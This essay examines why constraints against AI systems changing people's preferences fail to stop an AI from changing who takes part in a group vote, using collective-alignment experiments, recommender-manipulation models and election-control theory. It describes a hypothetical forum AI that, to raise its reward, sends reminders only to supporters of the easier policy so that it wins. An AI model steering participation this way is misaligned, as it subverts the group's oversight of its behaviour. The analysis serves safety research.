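# Why constraints that protect preferences miss manipulation of who participates

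## AI systems that serve a group's decision

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, but it leaves open which people should decide what a system should do. Some proposals give that decision to a group, such as the users of a platform, the citizens of a country or everyone the system affects. The group decides by a vote or another agreed procedure, and the AI system then serves whatever the group has decided. Because the system might manipulate the group, researchers have proposed rules against changing people's preferences. But a group's decision also depends on who takes part, and a system may be able to change who takes part without changing anyone's opinions.

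### Why let a group decide

At present, AI developers write the rules for their own systems. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic published an 84-page "constitution" for its Claude models in January 2026 and that Microsoft published a code of conduct for its AI on 14 September. Anthropic consulted outside reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official. Another reviewer, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that the company does not present the document as a constitution in the legal sense, one that flows from the governed.

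Part of the objection to this arrangement is about power. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) argues that whoever shapes a model's constitution shapes the model, and that a small number of private actors now have this power. He proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected citizens choose three constitutions, and that developers be required to adopt one of them if they want federal contracts.

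Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues expect other benefits from asking a broad group (*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, 2024). The system would probably be fairer, since more people's input would count. Feedback on questions of fact would tend to be more accurate, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important. People would also be more willing to accept the result. Because preferences and laws change, *AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests consulting the affected population again periodically, for example with a vote, and updating the system's behaviour to match.

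Another argument starts from moral disagreement. The philosopher Iason Gabriel made it in 2020, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) takes it up. People are not going to agree on the true moral theory, so a developer should look for principles that people widely hold to be fair. A procedure that gives no party an arbitrary advantage can produce such principles, and people may accept the outcome even when they would have chosen differently. This argument relies on the procedure more than on the content of the result, so it is much weaker if one party can quietly arrange who takes part.

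*Position* (2026) points out that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms, so a legitimate process can still yield a bad rule. That is a reason to doubt whether an AI system should serve a group's decision at all. The paper's other objection, which bears more directly on participation, is that aligning a system to "aggregate preference" in practice means aligning it to whichever preferences the developer happened to sample with its feedback budget.

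### A real case and a current proposal

Huang and colleagues, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, tried the idea on a working language model. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it. The recruits used a modified version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation.

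The team then had to get from votes to rules. Software sorted the recruits into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and the team scored each statement *s* by its "group-aware consensus", the product across groups *g* of the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees:

GAC(*s*) = ∏<sub>*g*</sub> P(agree | *g*, *s*)

Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates makes it hard for a statement to be selected with support from only one group. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72. The team took the top-scoring statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with 90% and 80% agreement would have just missed it.

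Finally, the team merged near-duplicates, reworded the statements as instructions and trained a model on them. For comparison, it trained a second model that differed only in using Anthropic's own constitution. The model trained on the public's statements showed less bias than the second on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, and did about as well on language and mathematics. The two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts.

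OpenAI's exercise the following year gave the public less control. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how about 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts. The company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. It adopted some of the changes the comparison suggested and deferred or set aside others after internal review. The public's role was therefore advisory, whereas the proposals at issue here have the system follow the group's result.

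*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, May 2026) proposes involving the group much more closely in the system's daily operation. The method first trains a "reward model" for each of many people, a small model that predicts how much that person would like a given answer. These models share a set of basic components and differ only in how they weight them, so adding a new person takes relatively few questions. A selection of the models serves as a jury. When the AI system has several candidate answers, each juror model ranks them, a voting rule combines the rankings, and the system gives the winning answer. As society's values shift, the operator recruits new people and adds their models to the pool.

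Under this scheme, people don't have to show up to take part, because models of them sit on a jury. But somebody has to pick the jury. In a proof of concept that used simulated people with the values of different centuries, Freedman picked jurors at random, with equal numbers from each period. Both the composition of the jury and the voting rule could change the outcome substantially.

### Eligible body, participants, aggregation rule, verdict

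All these schemes have the same four parts. The *eligible body* is everyone entitled to take part in the group's decision. The *participants* are the members of that body whose input counts, such as those who vote in an election. The *aggregation rule* is the procedure that combines their inputs into a single result. The *verdict* is that result, which the AI system then serves.

In symbols, let *E* be the eligible body, *P* the participants (a subset of *E*), *x<sub>i</sub>* the input of person *i*, and *F* the aggregation rule. Then

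verdict = *F*(*x<sub>i</sub>* for every *i* in *P*).

Someone who belongs to *E* but not to *P* does not appear on the right-hand side, however strong that person's views. The verdict can therefore change if the rule changes, if the participants' input changes, or if different people participate.

In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the eligible body was roughly the adult population of the United States, the participants were the 1,002 recruits, the aggregation rule was the consensus score with its cut-off (plus some manual editing), and the verdict was the constitution. These terms fit imperfectly, because an adult whom the survey company never approached could not have joined and voted. Conitzer and colleagues draw a similar distinction between the "stakeholder population", meaning everyone the system will affect, and the smaller group that a developer has the resources to ask.

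Deciding who is eligible to participate is hard. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system as a function of its stakeholders' stated preferences but leaves open who exactly the stakeholders are. The problem of participation arises even after someone has decided who they are.

The group's decision also depends on the aggregation rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, A, B and C, and three rules pick different winners from the same ballots. Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, puts A first. Ranked pairs puts B first. With only two options and a simple majority, this problem disappears, but the decision still depends on who takes part.

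### How many people take part

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules, mostly assumes that everyone votes. In *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice*, Meir (2025) objects that this is far from normal practice. He reports typical participation rates of 73% for US company boards, 52% to 62% for US presidential elections, 53% for votes in the Israeli parliament, 30% to 80% for Swiss referenda, and 1% to 14% for participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money.

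Meir warns that this is not a systematic study. Participants are a majority of those eligible in three of the five settings, so the figures don't show that they are usually a minority. But under a simple majority rule, a minority of those eligible can be enough to decide the matter whenever some people stay away. Just over 31% of the eligible body can decide at a turnout of 62%, and just over 5% can at a turnout of 10%.

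Public input into AI has so far been at the very bottom of this range. The 1,002 recruits who represented all American adults were far fewer than one in 100,000 of them. But they were chosen to resemble the population, unlike voters in participatory budgeting, who select themselves.

Low participation does not necessarily distort a group's decision. If a random half of a million people vote, an option with 60% support is practically certain to win. According to a study of Swiss referenda that Meir cites, higher turnout would probably not have changed the results. Low participation becomes a problem when people with some preferences are more likely to vote than people with others. In participatory budgeting, some age, racial and income groups vote at substantially higher rates than others. Even on company boards, more than 3% of decisions would flip if every member voted, according to an estimate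 Meir cites.

### A vote among 1,000 people

Suppose 1,000 people can vote for one of two policies, A or B, and an AI system will carry out whichever wins. Of these people, 600 prefer A and 400 prefer B. If no one influences turnout, half of each side votes, and A wins by 300 to 200.

Now suppose the platform running the vote would benefit from B. It can predict fairly well who supports which policy, and it sends a reminder only to B's supporters. The reminder accurately states the date of the vote and explains how to take part. Turnout among B's supporters rises from 50% to 80%, while turnout among A's supporters stays the same.

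| | Prefer A | Prefer B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible body | 600 | 400 | |
| Votes without reminders | 300 | 200 | A |
| Votes with reminders to B's supporters only | 300 | 320 | B |

B wins by 320 to 300, and nobody has changed their mind about A or B. Turnout has risen from 50% to 62%, so anyone who judged the vote by participation alone would think it had improved.

B's 400 supporters can outvote A's 600 only if they vote at more than one and a half times the rate of A's supporters. If turnout among A's supporters is 50%, turnout among B's must exceed 75%. A would be certain to win if fewer than 200 of the 1,000 people stayed home, but when 500 stay home, the result can depend on who they are.

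The example uses an increase of thirty percentage points to keep the numbers round, but that is a large effect for a reminder. Selective reminders do work in practice, and a much smaller effect can change the result of a close contest. If 510 people preferred A, 490 preferred B, and half of each side voted, A would win by 255 to 245. Eleven more voters for B would reverse the result.

### Why a system might do this unasked

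In the example, somebody at the platform wants B to win. That motive is familiar, and Meir observes that candidates and lobbyists already have a strong incentive to recruit voters. An AI system could arrive at the same behaviour even if nobody at the platform wanted B to win.

Suppose the vote is about how an AI system should moderate a forum. Policy A requires it to judge each post in context, which is difficult, and policy B requires it to remove posts that contain any of fifty listed words, which is easy. The developer wants the system to obey the group, so it trains the system with a reward for how fully it satisfies the verdict. The system might score 0.6 under A and 0.95 under B. If it also sends out the notifications about the vote, reminding B's supporters to vote raises its expected reward, so training will tend to favour those reminders even though the developer never mentioned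 B. The reward depends on how well the system satisfies the verdict, regardless of how the verdict came about.

Bachmann and colleagues touch on a related danger when they discuss the requirement that nobody should end up worse off for having stated a preference. They warn that an AI system might not meet it, because the system may use what people tell it to advance its own core objective. This warning concerns how a system uses the input it receives, but in the forum example the system also affects whose input it receives.

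This is deduced from how the reward works, and it depends on four conditions. The system must be able to affect who votes, it must have some idea of how they would vote, and its training must account for effects far enough ahead to connect a reminder today with an easier task next month. One verdict must also be easier to carry out than the other, which will often be true because two policies that differ enough to be worth a vote will seldom be equally hard.

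## Constraints that protect individual preferences and beliefs

The forum system could also make its work easier by persuading people. If it kept showing A's supporters stories about biased moderators, some of them might come to prefer the list of fifty words, and B could win without any change in who voted. This would be a *within-person change*, a change in what a given person prefers or believes, and researchers have proposed several rules against it. A *preference-preservation constraint* forbids a system from changing individuals' preferences or beliefs, or from gaining by changing them. Some of these rules forbid only the gain, so they allow a system to change people a great deal if it gains nothing by doing so.

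### A model in which people change their minds

Engineers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the system takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. A fixed reward function scores each step. The aim of training is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects the most reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

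A fixed reward function leaves no room for a person who changes their mind. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make room with a Dynamic Reward MDP, which has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states *θ* of the person, where a cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
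- *A*, the actions open to the system
- *T*(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, *θ*<sub>*t*+1</sub> | *s<sub>t</sub>*, *θ<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*), the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the present ones and the system's action
- *R<sub>θ</sub>*, a separate reward function for each cognitive state

The person's next cognitive state depends on the action *a<sub>t</sub>*, so the system can change the person as well as the world. After the change, the person judges actions by a different reward function. The same action can then score low under the old function and high under the new one, and the designer has to decide which score counts.

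The model also defines influence. A policy influences a person if it makes any sequence of the person's cognitive states more or less likely than it would be if the system did nothing.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a man called Bob can be in a "natural" or an "influenced" cognitive state. At each step the system either shows him conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state, or does nothing, which returns him to the natural one. Each version of Bob scores the two actions differently:

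| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system's reward at each step is Bob's reaction at that time, which is roughly how a recommender system learns from clicks. Doing nothing for *H* steps earns 10*H*. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 at the first step, when Bob is still in his natural state, and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100*H* − 200. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and showing conspiracy theories earns 0. Over three steps, showing conspiracy theories earns more, 100 compared with 30, and over ten steps it earns 800 compared with 100. Natural Bob would value those ten steps of conspiracy theories at −1,000.

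Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana hates the nudges, while energized Diana is glad of them and wants more. Many people who side with natural Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana. If they are right about both cases, no formula that uses only the numbers can give the right answer in both.

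Bob is invented, but there is evidence that platforms affect people in ways they didn't ask for. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to the feed shifted the emotions users expressed. In another experiment, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election became less polarized and reported higher well-being, though they read less news. These results show that a system could have such effects if its training rewarded them, but not that any system aimed to change people.

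### Serving the preferences people start with

The simplest remedy is to score everything by the person's initial reward function, *R*<sub>*θ*<sub>0</sub></sub>. If Bob starts in his natural state, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 every time, however much he later comes to like them, so the system does nothing. The rule still lets people change, but it removes the most obvious incentive to manipulate them, which is that they can be easier to please afterward.

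But it also protects bad starting points. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy material and to draw him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, since Bob will still ask for the same material.

More surprisingly, a system that serves a person's initial preferences can have a reason to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. The best policy by his initial preferences is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he loses 10 points per step by his new preferences.

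### Penalizing unnatural change

People's preferences change even without an AI system, so a constraint might allow the changes that would have happened anyway. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this on simulated users. They approximated "natural" change by asking how a user's preferences would develop if the recommendations were random. They then measured how far a recommender had shifted a user's preferences by scoring the same items twice, once using the user's current preferences and once using the preferences the user would have had naturally. If a recommender has turned a keen gardener into a keen gambler, its gambling videos score well under the user's current preferences and badly under the natural ones.

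The penalized recommender maximized the equally weighted sum of three scores, based on the user's present, initial and natural preferences. The researchers compared it with two recommenders that maximized engagement alone, one over a single step and the other over a longer horizon.

| Recommender | Present preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
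| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving users into a narrow range of preferences where their choices were more predictable. Judged by their initial or natural preferences, the content they ended up watching had negative value. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

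The rise in the sum is less impressive than it looks, because the penalized recommender trained on the same quantity the table reports. The method also worked when the researchers had to estimate users' preferences from past choices, as a real platform would, which is more encouraging. A penalized recommender trained only on a learned model of the users scored 15.52 on their true preferences, while its unpenalized counterpart scored 3.36. But the users were still simulated, and the researchers had deliberately built an environment that rewarded manipulation.

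### Removing the gain from influence

A system might be safe enough if it had no reason to change people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the state of the world into "delicate" and "robust" parts. The delicate parts are those that are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. An action can affect the reward along several causal paths, and the method trains the system only on the effect that does not pass through anything delicate.

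To do this, the designer picks a default action and estimates how the delicate part, *Z*, would develop after it. The training process then scores every candidate action as though *Z* had developed that way, so the system gets no credit for winning people over. The designer can estimate the default by simulating a trusted policy, by using a rule for how *Z* usually changes, or by freezing *Z* at its present value. When *Z* is a person's preferences, freezing it means serving their initial preferences.

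The paper illustrates this with an agent fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path, and the agent can shove them into the river. An ordinary agent shoves them. If the person's position counts as delicate, the agent goes the long way, because it gets no credit for a path it cleared itself. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

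The method removes the system's incentive to change people's preferences, but the system can still change them as a side effect. In the researchers' simulation of a recommender, users grew more interested in whatever they were shown. The method slowed this drift in preferences, but even random recommendations caused some. The method therefore makes a system safe only where accidental influence is mostly harmless, a property the researchers call "stability" and say seems hard to prove. Stability is plausible for political opinions, which already withstand pressure from many directions, but less plausible for a lonely person who talks to one chatbot all day.

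### Forbidding deception

A system can leave someone's basic values alone and still change what they want by misinforming them. In the Dynamic Reward MDP, beliefs are part of *θ*, so a rule that protects all of *θ* would also rule out persuading people with good evidence. Kanwal and Tran instead model a person's beliefs, *b*, separately from their preferences. They propose that a system must not be expected to increase the factual error in any belief that influences the person's preferences:

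E[error(*b*<sub>*t*+1</sub>)] ≤ error(*b<sub>t</sub>*)

If someone opposes a new bus route because they think it costs ten times what it does, the system may correct them or say nothing, but it may not make the error worse. This rule is stricter than a ban on false statements in one respect, because it also forbids misleading selections of true facts, which can increase error. It applies to questions of fact, not to moral disagreements. Somebody has to supply the standard of evidence.

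In another respect the rule is narrower than an ordinary ban on lying, which would forbid giving people a false date for a vote. A false date would hardly affect anyone's view of whether A is better than B, so it might not count as an error in a belief that influences preferences.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight answers to the question of which preferences a system should serve when preferences can change. The third column of the table gives the best policy for Bob if he starts in his natural state and the horizon is at least three steps.

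| Notion | Preferences that score each step | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Influence him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Influence him | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Do nothing | Lock-in, and can still reward influence |
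| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Do nothing | Can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, with all influence forbidden | Do nothing | May leave little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Present ones, looking only one step ahead | Do nothing | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Those the designer declares correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
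| ParetoUD | Those of every cognitive state the person could reach | Do nothing | Often permits only inaction |

The paper classes the natural-shift penalty and path-specific objectives as close relatives of natural shifts reward. Both would work well for Bob. Derek is a harder case because he would keep longing to be a poet if the system left him alone, so scoring by those natural preferences again means pushing him into a life he will hate.

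The paper proposes ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability". A system may follow a policy only if every version of the person would judge it at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that cannot be improved for one version without becoming worse for another. In Bob's case, natural Bob judges every other policy worse than inaction, so the system can only do nothing. The same rule prevents the trainer from ever nudging Diana.

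Every notion on the list therefore either rewards some unwanted influence or is too cautious to be very useful. The examples are tiny and use made-up numbers, so they prove that each notion can fail but not how often it would. They also don't show that the constraints are worthless, since five of the eight leave natural Bob alone, while the real-time reward, which resembles current recommender systems, does not.

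Kanwal and Tran think ParetoUD would recommend inaction far too often, and they propose giving the system an influence budget. They measure the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under a baseline policy, which might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The budget limits both the distance at any single step and the total over time. This would permit some nudging of Diana.

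The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and its use of averages creates a loophole. If a system is equally likely to push someone one unit to the left or one unit to the right on a political scale, the person's expected position does not change, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the full range of likely outcomes, as the 2024 definition of influence does, would close this loophole.

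### From one person to a group

All of this concerns a single person. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could be adapted to a group by letting *θ* stand for the group's combined preferences. Kanwal and Tran expect groups to be harder because people also influence one another, and they leave the problem open. If the combined preference moves from A to B, a single *θ* also does not show whether people changed their minds or different people took part.

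Keeping these apart requires two variables for each member *i* of the eligible body: a cognitive state *θ<sub>i</sub>*, and an indicator *p<sub>i</sub>* that is 1 if the person takes part and 0 if not. With *n* people, the transition function becomes

*T*(*s*′, *θ*′<sub>1</sub>, …, *θ*′<sub>*n*</sub>, *p*′<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*′<sub>*n*</sub> | *s*, *θ*<sub>1</sub>, …, *θ<sub>n</sub>*, *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p<sub>n</sub>*, *a*)

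where the primes mark values at the next step. The verdict is still *F* applied to the participants' inputs, but each input *x<sub>i</sub>* now depends on *θ<sub>i</sub>*, and the participants are the people with *p<sub>i</sub>* = 1.

The system's action *a* can now affect the verdict through the *θ<sub>i</sub>* or the *p<sub>i</sub>*. The two are related, since people who care more about an issue are more likely to vote on it. But taking part also depends on circumstances in the outside world, *s*, such as whether a notice arrived, how long the form is and whether the deadline falls on a working day. A system that gives some people a two-minute form and others a twenty-minute one can change who takes part without changing anyone's view of A or B.

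A reminder is a slightly less clear case, because it may change what someone believes about the date of the vote. However, *θ<sub>i</sub>* covers what affects a person's judgment of the system's actions, and the date normally doesn't affect that judgment. In the vote among 1,000 people, the reminders to B's supporters changed 120 of the *p<sub>i</sub>* from 0 to 1 but didn't change anyone's preference between A and B.

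The strictest rule about influence from the one-person model can be applied to everyone in the group. For each person *i*, the probabilities of *θ<sub>i</sub>*'s possible future paths must then be the same as if the system had done nothing. This rule does not include participation, *p<sub>i</sub>*. A designer could also protect participation or the verdict itself, but either would be a further constraint that does not follow from protecting what each person thinks.

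Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender already contains a variable much like *p<sub>i</sub>*. Users who clicked on their recommendations became more loyal, and more loyal users were more likely to return at the next step. Without any constraint, the recommender gradually drew in users with predictable tastes and made those tastes more predictable. The researchers classed preferences as delicate but treated loyalty and the mix of active users as robust, because they assumed that a platform may fairly build loyalty through good service. As intended, their method slowed the drift in preferences and left the drift in loyalty almost unchanged. That is sensible for a platform that recommends articles. But if the platform also treated clicks as votes on how it should behave, loyalty, which the method doesn't protect, would determine who voted.

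## Why a change in who participates passes these constraints

The argument that preference-preservation constraints leave a gap has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The verdict depends on what the participants prefer and on who the participants are.
2. A preference-preservation constraint restricts what a system does to people's preferences and beliefs, or what it gains by changing them. It does not restrict what the system does to participation.
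3. A system can change who participates without changing anyone's preferences or beliefs.
4. Therefore a system can change the verdict and still satisfy the constraint.

The conclusion concerns what the constraint allows. A system that never interferes with participation is therefore no counterexample.

### Does the verdict depend on who participates?

Under almost any sensible rule, the verdict depends on who participates if people disagree. Suppose only that a person who votes alone gets the option they like best. If Ann prefers A and Ben prefers B, the verdict is A when only Ann votes and B when only Ben votes. A rule could avoid this only by overruling at least one of them when they are the only voter.

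A change in who participates can't change the result if everyone agrees, and it is unlikely to if almost everyone does. If 950 of 1,000 people prefer A, B can win only if its 50 supporters vote at more than 19 times the rate of A's supporters. Even if all 50 vote, at least 901 of A's supporters have to stay home. The constraints therefore miss the most manipulation on contested questions, which are also the questions a group most needs a vote to settle.

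### Do the constraints leave participation alone?

Even a ban on all influence over what people think does not rule out changing who participates. The clearest example is Freedman's jury scheme, in which models of people vote. If the system picked different models from the pool, the verdict could change, but the people they represent would not hear about the switch, so it could not affect what they think.

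The constraints that remove the gain from influence don't prevent this either. Under Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific method, the forum system would get no credit for changing opinions. But reminding B's supporters to vote doesn't change anyone's opinion, so the system gets full credit for raising its score from 0.6 to 0.95. An accurate reminder also passes Kanwal and Tran's rule against increasing factual error, and it uses none of their influence budget if the budget measures only changes in preferences.

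ParetoUD is an exception, because it has people judge both the results of a policy and their own future selves. Extended to a group, it would allow a policy only if every member judged it at least as good as the system doing nothing. A's supporters would reject reminders that help B, so the system could not send them. But the system also could not remind all 1,000 people if that made either side even slightly more likely to win, since someone on the other side would object. ParetoUD prevents this manipulation by giving every member a veto, which makes it unsuitable for a group that votes because its members disagree.

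### Can a system change participation alone?

A reminder can change what someone believes about the date of the vote, even if it doesn't change what they believe about A and B. A constraint that protected every belief would therefore forbid reminders, but it would also forbid announcing the vote. A constraint that protects only beliefs relevant to choosing between A and B allows the system to announce the vote, even to B's supporters alone. A designer could also require the system to tell everyone or no one, but that would be a rule about who participates.

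One might also object that a wish to vote or stay home is itself a preference that deserves protection. That would be a reason to widen the constraint, but it does not show that the narrower versions work.

A weakness of the argument as stated is that a system may not be able to change participation enough to change the outcome. In the vote among 1,000 people, if reminders raised turnout among B's supporters from 50% to only 60%, B would get 240 votes and still lose to A's 300. The conclusion therefore holds only where the system's effect on participation is larger than the margin, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

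Participation and opinion also tend to change together. Someone who receives a reminder may read about the two policies before voting and change their mind. It is therefore useful to measure how much of a change in the result comes from participation and how much from opinion.

### Splitting a change in support

Let *s<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if person *i* preferred A before the system acted and 0 if they preferred B, and let *s*′<sub>*i*</sub> be the same for their preference afterward. Let *P* be the people who would have participated without the system and *P*′ the people who actually do. The change in average support for A is then

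mean<sub>*P*′</sub>(*s*′) − mean<sub>*P*</sub>(*s*) = mean<sub>*P*′</sub>(*s*′ − *s*) + [mean<sub>*P*′</sub>(*s*) − mean<sub>*P*</sub>(*s*)]

This equation is always true because the right-hand side only adds and subtracts the new participants' average prior support for A. The term mean<sub>*P*′</sub>(*s*′ − *s*) is the within-person change, which is how far the new participants have changed their minds. The term in square brackets is the composition change, which is how far the new participants differed from the old ones before anyone changed their mind.

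Without reminders, 300 of the 500 participants (60%) prefer A. When B's supporters get reminders, 300 of 620 (48.4%) do. Nobody has changed their mind, so the within-person term is zero and the whole fall of 11.6 percentage points is composition change.

Suppose the system also affects opinions. In one mixed case, it sends the same reminders and persuades 31 of A's voters to switch to B. In another, the reminders lead six of B's voters to read up on the policies and switch to A.

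| | Votes for A and B | Support for A | Within-person change | Composition change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminders | 300 to 200 | 60.0% | | |
| Reminders only | 300 to 320 | 48.4% | 0 | −11.6 |
| Reminders, and 31 switch to B | 269 to 351 | 43.4% | −5.0 | −11.6 |
| Reminders, and 6 switch to A | 306 to 314 | 49.4% | +1.0 | −11.6 |

In the last row, everyone who changed their mind moved toward A, yet the verdict changed from A to B. An auditor who checked only whether the system had turned people against A would find the opposite.

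The split is not unique when both terms are non-zero. One could instead measure how far the *old* participants changed their minds, then compare the two groups' opinions afterward. When 31 of the original 500 people switch to B, this method gives a within-person change of −6.2 points and a composition change of −10.4, which still total −16.6. In the running example, nobody changes their mind, so both methods attribute the whole change to composition.

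A rule that stops people's preferences from changing sets the within-person term to zero but does not limit the composition term. Identifying which term changed the result is also difficult, because ballots don't record what the new participants thought beforehand or who would have voted without the system. An official who expected 60% support for A and counted 48.4% could not tell persuasion from selective mobilization using the totals alone.

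### Manipulation, bribery and control

Voting theorists have long distinguished changing votes from changing who votes. Xia (2012), in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, describes three kinds of strategic behaviour. In *manipulation*, voters misreport their preferences to get a better result. In *bribery*, an outsider gets some voters to change their votes. In *control*, an outsider adds or deletes votes.

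Lin (2010), in *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections*, illustrates the first two with an election among x, y and z. Each of 122 voters vetoes the option they like least, and the option with the fewest vetoes wins. If everyone is honest, x gets 40 vetoes, y gets 35 and z gets 47, so y wins. Of the voters who veto z, 22 like x best. If six of them pretend to like y least, x wins. An outsider could get the same result by bribing three of the voters who veto x to veto y instead. Lin gives no numbers for control, but x also wins if six of the voters who veto x stay home.

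| | Vetoes of x | Vetoes of y | Vetoes of z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 40 | 35 | 47 | y |
| Manipulation: 6 of z's opponents veto y | 40 | 41 | 41 | x |
| Bribery: 3 of x's opponents veto y | 37 | 38 | 47 | x |
| Control: 6 of x's opponents stay home | 34 | 35 | 47 | x |

In the notation used earlier, where the verdict is *F*(*x<sub>i</sub>* for every *i* in *P*), manipulation and bribery change some of the inputs *x<sub>i</sub>*, while control changes *P*. In persuasion, as in bribery, someone else causes the input to change, but a persuaded voter votes sincerely, which a bribed voter may not do. *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* points out that bribery also resembles control, since the briber must choose which voters to approach.

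The formal study of control began with *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1987; published 1992). In it, a chairman wants a certain candidate to win and can alter the procedure but not the voters' preferences. The chairman knows what everyone prefers, and everyone votes sincerely. In control by adding voters, the problem is to decide whether there are *K* or fewer unregistered people whose registration would make the candidate win. In control by deleting voters, it is to decide whether disenfranchising *K* or fewer people would do so. The chairman can also divide the voters into committees that each nominate someone, or add, remove or regroup the candidates.

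Bartholdi and colleagues contrast the chairman's position with that of a strategic voter, who may claim any preference. The chairman has to choose among real people whose preferences are already fixed. A system that controls the notifications and obeys a preference-preservation constraint is in the same position as the chairman.

Later papers describe these operations in everyday terms. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) describes adding voters as a model of "highly targeted get-out-the-vote drives". *Weighted Electoral Control* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2013) describes a typical case in which a campaign decides which people to offer rides to the polls. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) interprets deleting voters as persuading people who planned to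 vote to abstain. The mathematics doesn't distinguish a lawful turnout drive from an unlawful purge of the register, so it can't show which kinds of control are objectionable.

### Majority rule resists misreporting but not control

A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can gain by misreporting a preference. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a rule for three or more options can be strategyproof only if some option can never win or one voter always gets their way. With two options, majority rule is strategyproof and has neither defect.

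To prove this, suppose someone prefers A and the other participants cast *a* votes for A and *b* for B. An honest vote makes the result *a* + 1 to *b*, while a vote for B makes it *a* to *b* + 1. Misreporting therefore moves the margin two votes toward B, which can turn a win for A into a tie or a defeat, but never the reverse. The same holds for B's supporters, so nobody gains by misreporting.

Majority rule is nevertheless easy to control. Suppose A leads by 300 to 200. B wins by 200 to 199 if 101 of A's voters stay home, or by 301 to 300 if 101 more of B's supporters vote. In general, an outsider has to add or remove one more vote than the margin. In the vote among 1,000 people, 200 of B's supporters stay home if nobody intervenes, which is more than enough to recruit from.

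Persuasion needs about half as many people as control, because each voter who switches takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If 51 of A's voters switch to B, B wins by 251 to 249. However, getting a supporter to vote may take much less effort than converting an opponent.

Strategyproofness and resistance to control are separate properties because strategyproofness compares two ballots the same participant could cast, with everyone else's participation held fixed. Proving that nobody has a reason to lie to the AI system therefore doesn't show whether the system can choose its voters.

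### Rules that make control hard to plan

Almost any rule allows control in principle, but under some rules it is difficult to work out which voters to add or remove. Bartholdi and colleagues suggested that this difficulty might protect elections. They measured it by whether the problem is *NP-hard*, which means at least as hard as every problem in a large family that includes finding the shortest tour of many cities. No known method is always fast for an NP-hard problem, and the time known methods need can grow exponentially with the problem's size.

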